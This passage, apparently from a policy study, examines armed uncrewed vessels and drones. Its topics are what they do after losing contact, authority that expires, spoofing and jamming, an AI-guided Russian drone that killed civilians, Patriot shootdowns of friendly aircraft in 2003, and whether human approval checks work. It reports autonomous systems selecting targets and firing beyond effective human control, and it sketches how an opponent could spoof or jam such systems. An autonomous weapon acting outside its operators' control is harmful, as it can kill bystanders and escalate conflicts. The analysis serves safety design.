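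The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions for Strategic Air Command, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, set two conditions. Procedures approved by the president had to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had to be impossible. The actions the commander could then take are still secret in the released version. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to warn his crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. Recall is a weaker safeguard than positive control because a bomber with a broken radio will continue to its target.

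The condition of a confirmed attack matters because communications often fail. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for RAND in those years, later wrote that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, and that its commander had passed his authority to subordinates who had similar outages. Eisenhower had wanted to prevent authority from spreading in this way. An uncrewed vessel may also lose contact often. If its link fails once a day and a real attack comes once in ten years, a rule that widens its authority whenever the link fails will widen it about 3,650 times for each attack.

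The nuclear example also gives only limited support to predelegation for a patrol vessel. Eisenhower gave the authority to senior officers with staffs to make sure that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. Losing one patrol vessel would not leave a country defenceless. Nobody ever had to apply the limits in a nuclear war, so the absence of an unauthorised nuclear attack does not prove that they worked.

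President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a nuclear launch. Shanahan calls the wider consensus encouraging but nonbinding. It applies only to nuclear weapons, so it does not cover a conventional missile on a patrol vessel.

### Authority that expires

An order that was sensible when a vessel left port may be dangerous six hours later. The simplest protection is to give the order an end time. For example, the vessel may fire within its limits until 6 p.m., and then needs a new order. Commanders can also reduce what the vessel is allowed to do the longer it is out of contact.

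| Time since command sent its last confirmed message | Authority to use weapons |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 minutes | Against targets that the fleet has identified |
| 5 to 20 minutes | Only to defend a crewed friendly ship under attack |
| More than 20 minutes | None |

The figures are only examples, and the right ones depend on how fast the situation can change. But on this schedule the patrol vessel's authority would be running out just as the aircraft appeared. The time limit has to run from when command sends the message rather than when the vessel receives it. The vessel also has to verify who sent the message, or an opponent could renew its authority with a false signal.

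This arrangement reduces the vessel's authority when contact fails, whereas nuclear predelegation increased a commander's authority. An opponent can exploit this by jamming the vessel for 20 minutes and then attacking. If nobody is aboard, losing the vessel may be acceptable to avoid a mistaken shot. If the vessel protects a crewed ship, the fleet should keep another way to defend that ship, so that jamming one link does not leave it exposed.

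A deadline can also encourage haste, because a crew about to lose permission to fire may fire while it still can. Software that plans ahead to complete its mission could do the same. Reducing the authority in steps gives both less reason to rush before the final deadline. Each shot should also need its own permission. Missile experts told the Government of Canada that the operator who shot at Flight 752 could probably have stopped his second missile in flight by ending its radar guidance, so it may be possible to reconsider even after a launch.

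A geographic limit removes a vessel's authority to use weapons outside a set area, but it fails if the vessel has drifted out while its navigation system still places it inside, as in the invented encounter. The designer can add a safety margin inside the boundary equal to the possible error in the vessel's position. If the possible error is five miles and the area is a square 20 miles on each side, the vessel may use weapons only in the central ten-by-ten-mile square. This removes three-quarters of the area, which gives the owner a good reason to improve the vessel's navigation. The margin should grow with the time since the last independent check of the vessel's position.

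The vessel's lost-link behaviour, not these limits, determines where it goes after its authority ends. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 separately restricts what some weapons may attack once they lose contact.

### Self-defence for a vessel with no crew

A crewed ship normally keeps the right to defend itself even when its other permissions have lapsed, because commanders can hardly ask sailors to wait until a missile hits them. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to protect, so its owner may let it respond only after an actual attack, not to apparent hostile intent. This avoids the hardest judgment, which is whether another force intends to attack, but the vessel may be unable to fire back once it has been hit.

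The owner may object that a vessel that cannot defend itself is easy to steal. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby. China returned it five days later after a diplomatic protest. But if the frigate sends sailors to board the patrol vessel, shooting at them would mean killing people to keep a machine. The owner can limit the damage from a capture by leaving the most secret equipment ashore or making its data easy to erase.

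Losing a machine can still cause a crisis. The Government of Canada lists Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019 among three events that brought Iran and the United States to the brink of open hostilities. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The drone's lack of a crew seems to have helped restrain him, but only after his government had prepared an attack.

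The case for letting the vessel fire is stronger when the aim is to protect people on another ship. But a 20-minute-old fleet report cannot establish that such a ship is nearby and under attack. If the vessel's own sensors cannot confirm where that ship is and what is attacking it, there is no sound basis for firing.

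## Setting how an uncrewed system behaves when its link is lost

Even without permission to fire, the patrol vessel needs instructions about where to go when its link fails. Civil aviation sets such instructions before takeoff. *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions to controllers, lists the minimum that a drone's lost-link procedure should contain: the drone's route, the points where it will circle, its altitudes, how it will communicate and where it can end its flight if nobody can recover it.

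The designer also has to decide when a link counts as lost. Some Ukrainian drones lost Starlink for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. If the patrol vessel reacted after ten seconds of silence, it would turn for home at each dropout and resume its patrol when the signal returned. The frigate's captain, who knows nothing about the link, would see an armed vessel repeatedly changing course near his ship. Waiting two minutes would prevent this, but the aircraft covers 16 miles in that time. It seems better to lock the weapons within seconds and change course only after a longer silence. The vessel should then resume its patrol only on a new order from its operator.

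### Five possible behaviours

Returning home is usually the least alarming choice, because the other side sees the vessel leave. But if home lies beyond the frigate, the vessel will start by heading straight for the frigate, so the return route should begin with a leg away from any ship in sight. Returning also depends on reliable positioning, according to Melon Robotics' *Loss of Comms*, an engineering guide that covers underwater vehicles. If the vessel's recorded position is wrong by five miles, its whole route shifts by five miles and may cross a border the planners meant to avoid.

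Waiting in place avoids a long journey on bad navigation, but an armed vessel sitting silently in a shipping lane can look like an ambush, or like a wreck that anyone can board. If false satellite signals make the stationary vessel appear to drift east, its software will correct by steering it west, out of position.

A waiting vessel is also a hazard to other boats. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie hit a small uncrewed research vessel that was holding its position automatically. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that only about a foot of the research vessel's hull showed above the water. It could not sound a warning or move aside on its own. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that its navigation cameras were off and its pilot was working from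 home. The accident involved no lost link or escalation, and the only injury was minor, but a similar collision between an armed uncrewed vessel and a foreign fishing boat could start a dispute.

Continuing the route with the weapons locked keeps a mission such as surveillance going. But the other side sees no change and cannot tell that the weapons are locked. The vessel may also enter another country's waters if its estimate of its own position is wrong.

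In March 2026, Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian ports strayed and came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) gives Russian interference with satellite navigation as a likely cause, but notes that long flights also magnify small errors. An uncorrected error of three degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course after 1,000 kilometres. The power station was less than 50 kilometres from one of the ports under attack.

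More drones strayed in the following months. Latvia's prime minister and defence minister resigned in May after one incursion, and a Romanian jet shot down a drone over Estonia (WTOP News, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks, while Kyiv blames Russian jamming (Hindustan Times, *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*). Russia's foreign intelligence service threatened Latvia, claiming without evidence that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from there (The Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). In November, at least four drones strayed in one night, and the alerts reached a city of 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine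 exchange strikes*, 2026).

None of these reports describes fighting between Russia and NATO as a result. But the countries under the flight paths support Ukraine, and Ukraine apologised. A country would probably be less patient with a rival's vessel that strayed in the same way.

A system may also finish an engagement that a person has already approved. The other side sees an ordinary attack. If the weapon has locked onto the target with its own camera, an error in its estimated position matters little, but if it is flying to coordinates, it may hit the wrong place. The main danger is that the approval becomes outdated. The target may surrender when the operator can no longer stop the attack, or the weapon may lose sight of the target and lock onto something similar. The designer can limit this danger by making the approval expire quickly and having the weapon cancel the attack if it loses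 its target.

The riskiest choice is to let the system keep selecting targets. If it is in the wrong place, it will apply its targeting permissions to ships and aircraft its commander never considered. Its government may also be unable to stop it after agreeing to a ceasefire, and the other side may then conclude that the government agreed in bad faith.

### Why jamming pushes designers toward autonomy

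Jamming is most effective in the last stage of an attack because the jammer is often near the target. In open air, a radio signal becomes four times as strong each time the distance to its source halves, so a drone that closes from one kilometre to 100 metres receives the jammer's noise 100 times as strongly, while its operator's signal weakens slightly. The drone also drops low, where hills and buildings can block the link.

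Designers in Ukraine and Russia have responded with what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator chooses the target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds even if the link fails. In a Ukrainian test in September 2026, each drone had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without a pilot's help, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the operator's decision has little time to become outdated.

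The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. By September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. One Ukrainian company sells an add-on guidance module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Both the ministry and the company have an interest in reporting success. The module's low price helps explain the rapid spread of AI guidance.

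Last-mile autonomy is of little use if jamming cuts the link before the operator can see a target. Automating target selection solves that problem and removes the need for a radio signal that could reveal where the operator is.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. One hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The primary account is a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian investigators and officers told Kramer that people chose the petrol station but the drone's software chose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

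Some parts of this account have stronger support than others:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drone | Investigators found no antennas, and the group sent no radio signals | Fairly firm, though the evidence comes from Ukraine |
| It carried a computer that could recognise objects | The Times photographed such computers in two other drones, and their maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model | Firm for those two drones, less direct for this one |
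| Its software chose the exact target | Ukrainian officials say that they read the code | Plausible, but it rests on the word of one side in the war |
| It was aiming at propane tanks | Officials say that its training covered them | An inference, because it hit a wall |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The presence of the computer alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because the computer also compared the ground with stored images to keep the drone on course. The code is the most important evidence. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

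People launched the drone and chose its destination, so the description of it as a weapon with "no human involvement", which War on the Rocks (2026) repeats, is overstated. The drone also had no link to lose, because its makers had built it to work without one. The case is evidence that a cheap drone can probably select a target without a link, but it provides little evidence about escalation, because Russia was already attacking the city.

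### Limits on space, time, targets and shots

Limiting the types of target a system can attack does not protect people near the target, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show. The software can also misclassify targets. An interviewee told GZERO Media that a system had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, though nobody died. The safest target lists contain only distinctive objects with nobody aboard, such as missiles in flight.

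A geographic limit is only as accurate as the system's recorded position, and jamming can prevent a satellite receiver from determining that position. An uncrewed vessel can then estimate its position from its speed and heading, but an unmeasured current of just under one knot will carry it five miles in six hours. A safety margin that grows with time can allow for this drift.

Spoofing, the use of falsified satellite signals, is harder to deal with. The receiver still shows a precise position, with no obvious sign that it is wrong. A safety margin based on drift may be far too small, because the opponent chooses the size of the error. A vessel following false signals for six hours at 20 knots could be 120 nautical miles from its last reliable fix. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas steered a yacht off course by slowly shifting its apparent position, while the bridge display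 showed it on a straight line. An opponent who wanted an incident could use this method to steer an armed vessel across a border while its software still allowed it to fire.

A geographic limit therefore needs a second way to find the vessel's position, such as radar bearings to a charted island, depth soundings or images of the terrain. If the two positions differ by more than the expected error, or the second is too old, the vessel should assume it is outside its area and lock its weapons. The patrol vessel last checked its position against an island six hours ago, so under this rule its weapons would already be locked. On the open ocean, with no landmarks, a vessel may have to keep its weapons locked for most of a patrol.

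A time limit has a similar weakness, because many systems set their clocks from navigation satellites. If an opponent can falsify the satellite time, the authority to fire may never expire. An ordinary quartz clock aboard the vessel is an inexpensive solution, since it usually gains or loses no more than a few seconds a day.

A limit on shots cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the software from repeating it. If the software mistakes one fishing boat for a missile boat, it will probably make the same mistake with the next. A government may also find it easier to explain one shot as an accident than five. In a group, the limit has to cover all the vessels together, because 20 vessels with the same software and one shot each could make the same mistake 20 times. Without links, the vessels cannot count each other's shots, so the commander has to divide a small number of shots among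 them before they sail.

### The tug accident

All these limits assume that a locked system stays locked. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California during a US Navy test. The vessel's engine started, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat, capsizing it and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

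The Navy preliminarily found that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" to start its engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* attributes the command to a person. According to TRT World, the person who blamed human error and software problems for the later collision between two drone boats also blamed them for this accident. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the vessel escaped human control for three minutes, but the Navy's statement does not support that claim.

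The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures, which it did not describe. Lost-link behaviour would not have prevented the accident, because the problem was an unwanted command rather than a lost link. A physical switch that disconnects the engine during a tow would have been a better safeguard. For the same reason, a weapon needs a lock that no single message can open. Nobody mistook the harbour accident for an attack, but a vessel suddenly accelerating toward a foreign frigate would look like an attempt to ram it.

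### Should the patrol vessel turn back, stop or signal?

The patrol vessel should signal first, then move away. It should not rely on an order to return to its area, because its software still places it inside that area and would not move it. Stopping is also a poor choice with a frigate five miles away, unless shoals or a border are nearby and the vessel cannot determine which course is safe.

The vessel should lock its weapons, keep its weapons radar off and broadcast a short message on the international distress and calling channel, stating that it is uncrewed, has lost contact with its operator and is leaving on a given course and speed. Broadcasting reveals its presence, but the frigate can already see it. The vessel should then head south at moderate speed, away from the frigate, as long as that course does not point it at the aircraft. It can do this without satellite navigation, using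 a compass to hold its course and its own radar to check that its distance from the frigate is growing. Once it has a fresh fix on an island, it can plan a route home.

At ten knots, the vessel will move less than a mile before the aircraft arrives. That won't protect it, but the captain can see that it is doing what it announced. He can't check whether its weapons are locked, so its course is the best evidence he has.

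A drone that loses its link in the United States may transmit the code 7400, and air traffic controllers then look up its planned procedure, according to the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), submitted to the UN's civil aviation agency, argued that a lost link needs its own code because the existing codes for radio failure and emergencies do not fit a drone that is still flying steadily. Britain has also adopted 7400, but the UN agency has not officially recognised it, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*. If a drone departs substantially from its announced route, controllers treat it like any unknown aircraft.

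A vessel that cannot manoeuvre normally shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. This signal does not quite fit a vessel that can still steer but has lost its operator. An international code for autonomous ships took effect in July 2026, but it is voluntary and covers only cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). The patrol vessel therefore has to report its condition in plain words, which the captain may not believe.

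### When to continue and when to stop

The military argument for letting uncrewed vessels keep operating after they lose contact is that an opponent could otherwise defeat a whole fleet with jammers, which are much cheaper than warships. A force that expects heavy jamming would have little reason to buy vessels that stop when they lose contact.

The stability argument for stopping is that nobody can correct or recall a system that has lost its link. Stopping also preserves jamming as a way for the frigate's captain to respond without shooting. If he believes that jamming will free the vessel to choose its own targets, he has to either tolerate the vessel or sink it. He has a reason to try jamming first if the vessel becomes less dangerous when it loses contact.

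Which case is stronger depends on the mission:

| Mission | Better default after losing the link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a rival's ships in peacetime | Signal and leave | The owner loses only some information |
| Clearing mines or carrying supplies in friendly waters | Continue without weapons | Stopping may endanger others, and a rival is unlikely to be nearby |
| Protecting a crewed ship from missiles | Continue, but fire only at missiles in flight | Sailors may die within seconds, and the target has nobody aboard |
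| Attacking a target in wartime that a person has just approved | Finish the attack within a short time limit | The decision is recent, and jamming would otherwise protect the target |
| Searching for targets where civilians or neutral ships may be present | Stop attacking and leave | A mistake could kill bystanders or bring in another country |

The last row is the hardest to defend to a commander who is losing a war. If jamming reaches so far that operators never see a target, last-mile autonomy cannot help, and stopping means giving up the attack. The argument for letting software choose targets is strongest in a small area where both sides are already fighting and civilians have left. Even there, the force must be able to confirm that no civilians remain and the system must be able to confirm that it is inside the area, both of which are harder under heavy jamming.

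## Keeping human approval effective

Suppose the patrol vessel's link holds long enough for a message to reach an officer with the fleet. The software has classified the approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends firing, which requires the officer's approval. This step is a safeguard only if the officer is realistically able to refuse.

An officer needs time to refuse a request, and the time budget for this aircraft gave command 60 seconds to decide. If one officer supervises three vessels and all three send a request at once, the third request will wait two minutes before anyone looks at it.

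The officer also needs information from a source other than the software, such as a flight plan or another ship's radar. If the screen shows only the vessel's own track and the label its software attached, the officer can do little more than repeat the software's conclusion. Knowing how the system fails also helps. An officer who has seen the software misclassify descending aircraft as missiles will check the altitude first.

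Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse without risking their career. Unless commanders treat mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals alike, approving is the safer choice for the officer. An officer who wrongly approves can say that the system and the procedures both supported the shot, while everyone will know that one who wrongly refuses overruled a correct warning.

Comparing how often officers refuse wrong recommendations and right ones shows whether the approval step works. In the earlier example of 20,000 approaches, the indicator gave 995 false alarms and 95 real ones. An officer who refuses 2% of recommendations at random blocks only about 20 of the false alarms and two of the real ones. An officer with a good second source might refuse 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, which blocks 796 mistaken shots and nine or ten justified ones.

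### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person can control a weapon in three main ways, and a slow link affects each differently.

| Form of control | What happens if no answer arrives | What a slow link does |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The vessel holds fire | Approval may come too late to stop a real attack |
| Supervision with a veto | The vessel fires | The veto may come after the shot |
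| Limits set in advance | The vessel follows its limits | The decision is unaffected, but new limits arrive late |

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley calls the first "in-the-loop" control and the second "on-the-loop" control. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Army's Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. He argues that people are very poor at on-the-loop control because they have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and then understand a situation within seconds.

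A veto sent over a slow link can arrive too late to stop a shot. With the delays in the earlier time budget, warning command and getting a veto back over the slow link takes 240 seconds, but the vessel has at most 200 seconds between classifying the aircraft and its last chance to fire. The officer still has a veto button, but pressing it can't stop the shot, so the vessel is fully autonomous even though nobody decided it should be. Over the fast link, the exchange takes 150 seconds, so the veto can work. A vessel under this form of control should therefore measure its link delay continuously and switch to holding fire when a veto could no longer arrive in time.

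Setting limits in advance gives people the most time to think. They can consult other sources and argue about difficult cases before the vessel sails, but they must decide without seeing the encounter. Most real systems combine the forms of approval, and confusion about which one applies at a given moment can kill people, as it did in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to operate at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. In its guidance, the Army at first told units not to use the automatic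 mode, according to Hawley, but it came to rely on the mode after Patriot fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the jet.

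The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The descending Tornado also met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide instead of on the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

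The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had understood that picture better.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, although *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The crew were fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on spotting false alarms. American investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet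 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

The crew's IFF query added little independent evidence because the software had already used the missing reply to help classify the Tornado as a missile.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. This incident is the closest of the three to the hypothetical encounter, in which the patrol vessel's radar alarms the frigate's captain.

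After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, a false track of a ballistic missile appeared. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

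The false track came from radar interference. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to each other could produce "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. According to US Central Command's summary, in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. In either version, the headquarters seems to have had no separate evidence with which to correct the battery.

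An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Patriot's record also explains why crews trusted it. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But they were also two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. A crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing an error and still have a substantial chance that its next engagement would be a mistake.

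Much of the cause lay in how Patriot was developed and tested, rather than with its crews. Earlier tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, and Hawley found that the Army had assumed operators would make up for this without testing the assumption. *Machine Failing* traces the problem to a development process that gathered most user feedback too late to change the basic design.

These losses were among allies, so they provide evidence about supervision but little about escalation. British investigators worked alongside the US Army and read the American crew's statements. A rival government would have had no such access and might have had to decide within hours whether the shot was deliberate.

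### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgment. Both errors can be fatal. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner even though the ship's computer had the plane's correct altitude.

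Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's stated competence also affected the results.

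Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to error than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. They also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers had seen reasons to expect either this result or the opposite. Officers' training might make them more careful, but the speed of modern battles might also lead them to rely on software.

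This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a navy's own officers would approve a wrong recommendation. Cadets could approve fewer wrong recommendations than civilians and still approve too many. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. Kahn and colleagues also accept that they can't prove training caused the difference.

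The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. It could not reproduce the hours of waiting before an alarm, which an American general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The results therefore apply much better to an alert, unhurried officer reviewing a list of proposed targets than to a crew on watch at three in the morning.

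Whether someone has had military training probably matters less than what they were taught about the machine, which would explain why the West Point result differs from the Patriot incidents. Both groups had military training, but West Point teaches its cadets about the responsible use of AI, while the Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system.

High stakes can make people less willing to follow a machine's recommendation. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study that found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage. The Patriot crews, by contrast, believed that a missile was about to hit them. A plausible explanation for both results is that people prefer to risk the mistake that frightens them less. An officer with the fleet is in no danger from an aircraft approaching an empty vessel, so may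 be more willing to refuse than the Patriot crews were.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still let fewer mistakes through overall. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and an officer catches half, so five get through. If an improved program makes only one mistake in 1,000, fewer than one will get through on average, even if the officer now catches only one mistake in ten. But the officer then contributes very little, and a commander who still counts on approval as a strong second safeguard is mistaken.

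### Designing the approval step

The simplest remedy is to make holding fire the default, so that the vessel shoots only if someone approves. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action. If that holds for officers, the default affects which mistake they find easier to make, because doing nothing means holding fire when each shot needs approval but letting the machine shoot when the officer has only a veto.

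The standby rule of 2003 was a default of this kind, and it failed because one order could mean both "prepare" and "fire". Only an approval that names a target should therefore release the weapon. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force imposed a stricter default, under which Patriot could not fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, but the rule was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept and Patriot launched none. Hawley thinks the rule was often too slow to work against ballistic missiles.

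Requiring a second source would have helped in both shootdowns, as long as that source was separate from the first. Another IFF query on the same channel could not have saved the Tornado, and a second Patriot radar might have contributed to the ghost track. For the patrol vessel, a camera image or a check with civilian air traffic control would count as separate, but a second program reading the same radar track would not. The evidence for this remedy is the British inquiry's judgment about what the crew lacked, which is weaker than an experiment comparing crews with and without a second source.

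Doubtful recommendations should be easier to refuse when the display shows their uncertainty and the age of the information behind them. The display on the *Vincennes* did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitudes taken at different times. *Machine Failing* reports that one of the system's engineers had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. The study quoted in Schneier on Security found that explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This supports showing uncertainty and age only indirectly, because an explanation may give the program's reasons without mentioning that they rest on a 20-minute-old report. The West Point test compared human and machine advice and did not test whether showing the information's age would change people's answers.

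Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long periods. Rotating operators through shorter watches should reduce boredom, although *Patriot Wars* cites no trial of this. But moving operators to new jobs every year or two does harm, because they leave before they become expert. Hawley found that the Army moved Patriot crews too often for them to become truly proficient.

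Commanders can use drills with planted errors to measure whether officers can refuse approval. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, and an unclassified extract from its full report, quoted by Hawley, recommends training with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added situations like those of 2003 to its Patriot training and encouraged crews to question the system's classifications, but simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still common in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The crews' training had also fallen short in that test. A decade later, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

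A drill should mix wrong recommendations with right ones, or an officer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. It also has to be long enough to give a reliable result. If an officer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A navy would need to combine results from many officers to judge how well the approval step works. It should also run some drills late in a watch, when people are tired.

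### The objection that approval only adds delay

Critics of human approval argue that it takes time and adds no judgment. They say that if an officer approves almost everything, the vessel would be better off firing at once or not carrying weapons. This argument has some merit. Hawley, despite his warnings, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people could not keep up if they tried to control each shot. He also describes operators whose presence amounts to "a warm body at the system's control station".

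The pressure to hurry is also growing. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven software let 20 people match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. If those 20 people handled the same number of targets, each target would get about a hundredth of the human attention it got in 2003. A military that buys software to save time will be reluctant to use that time for checking, and a lack of checking was part of what went wrong before the strike on the school at Minab.

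But a delay can help even if the person approving the strike exercises no judgment. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited. This only partly answers the critics, because software can also wait without a person. Designers should build in a pause wherever the target cannot do much harm in the meantime.

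People can add knowledge that the software lacks, and the best time to add it may be long before an encounter. Narrowing Patriot's criteria to the missiles that Iraq was known to have might have saved the Tornado's crew, and someone could have done it weeks earlier, when no alarm was sounding. The patrol vessel's limits may also be best set in advance. If drills show that its officers refuse wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, the navy should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and forbid the vessel to fire at aircraft until the officers have a separate source of information and enough time to use it.

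## Testing systems with missing, late and conflicting information

Drills can show how often an officer refuses a wrong recommendation, but they don't test the software that produced it. Most of that testing has to happen in a simulator, because a navy can't stage thousands of surprise meetings with a foreign frigate. Testers start with an encounter that the patrol vessel handles well when its information is good, then spoil the information in a controlled way to see what changes.

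| Disturbance | What testers do | What the vessel should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reports | Delete the fleet's report on friendly aircraft | Mark the aircraft as unknown and treat the airspace as unsearched |
| Late reports | Deliver a correct report 1, 5, 20 or 60 minutes after the observation | Widen the area of uncertainty and let old permissions lapse |
| Contradictory reports | Have the fleet call the aircraft hostile while the camera shows an airliner | Keep both reports, withhold the hostile label and take another look |
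| Wrong position | Move the vessel five miles without changing the position its software records | Notice the mismatch with a radar fix and lock its weapons |
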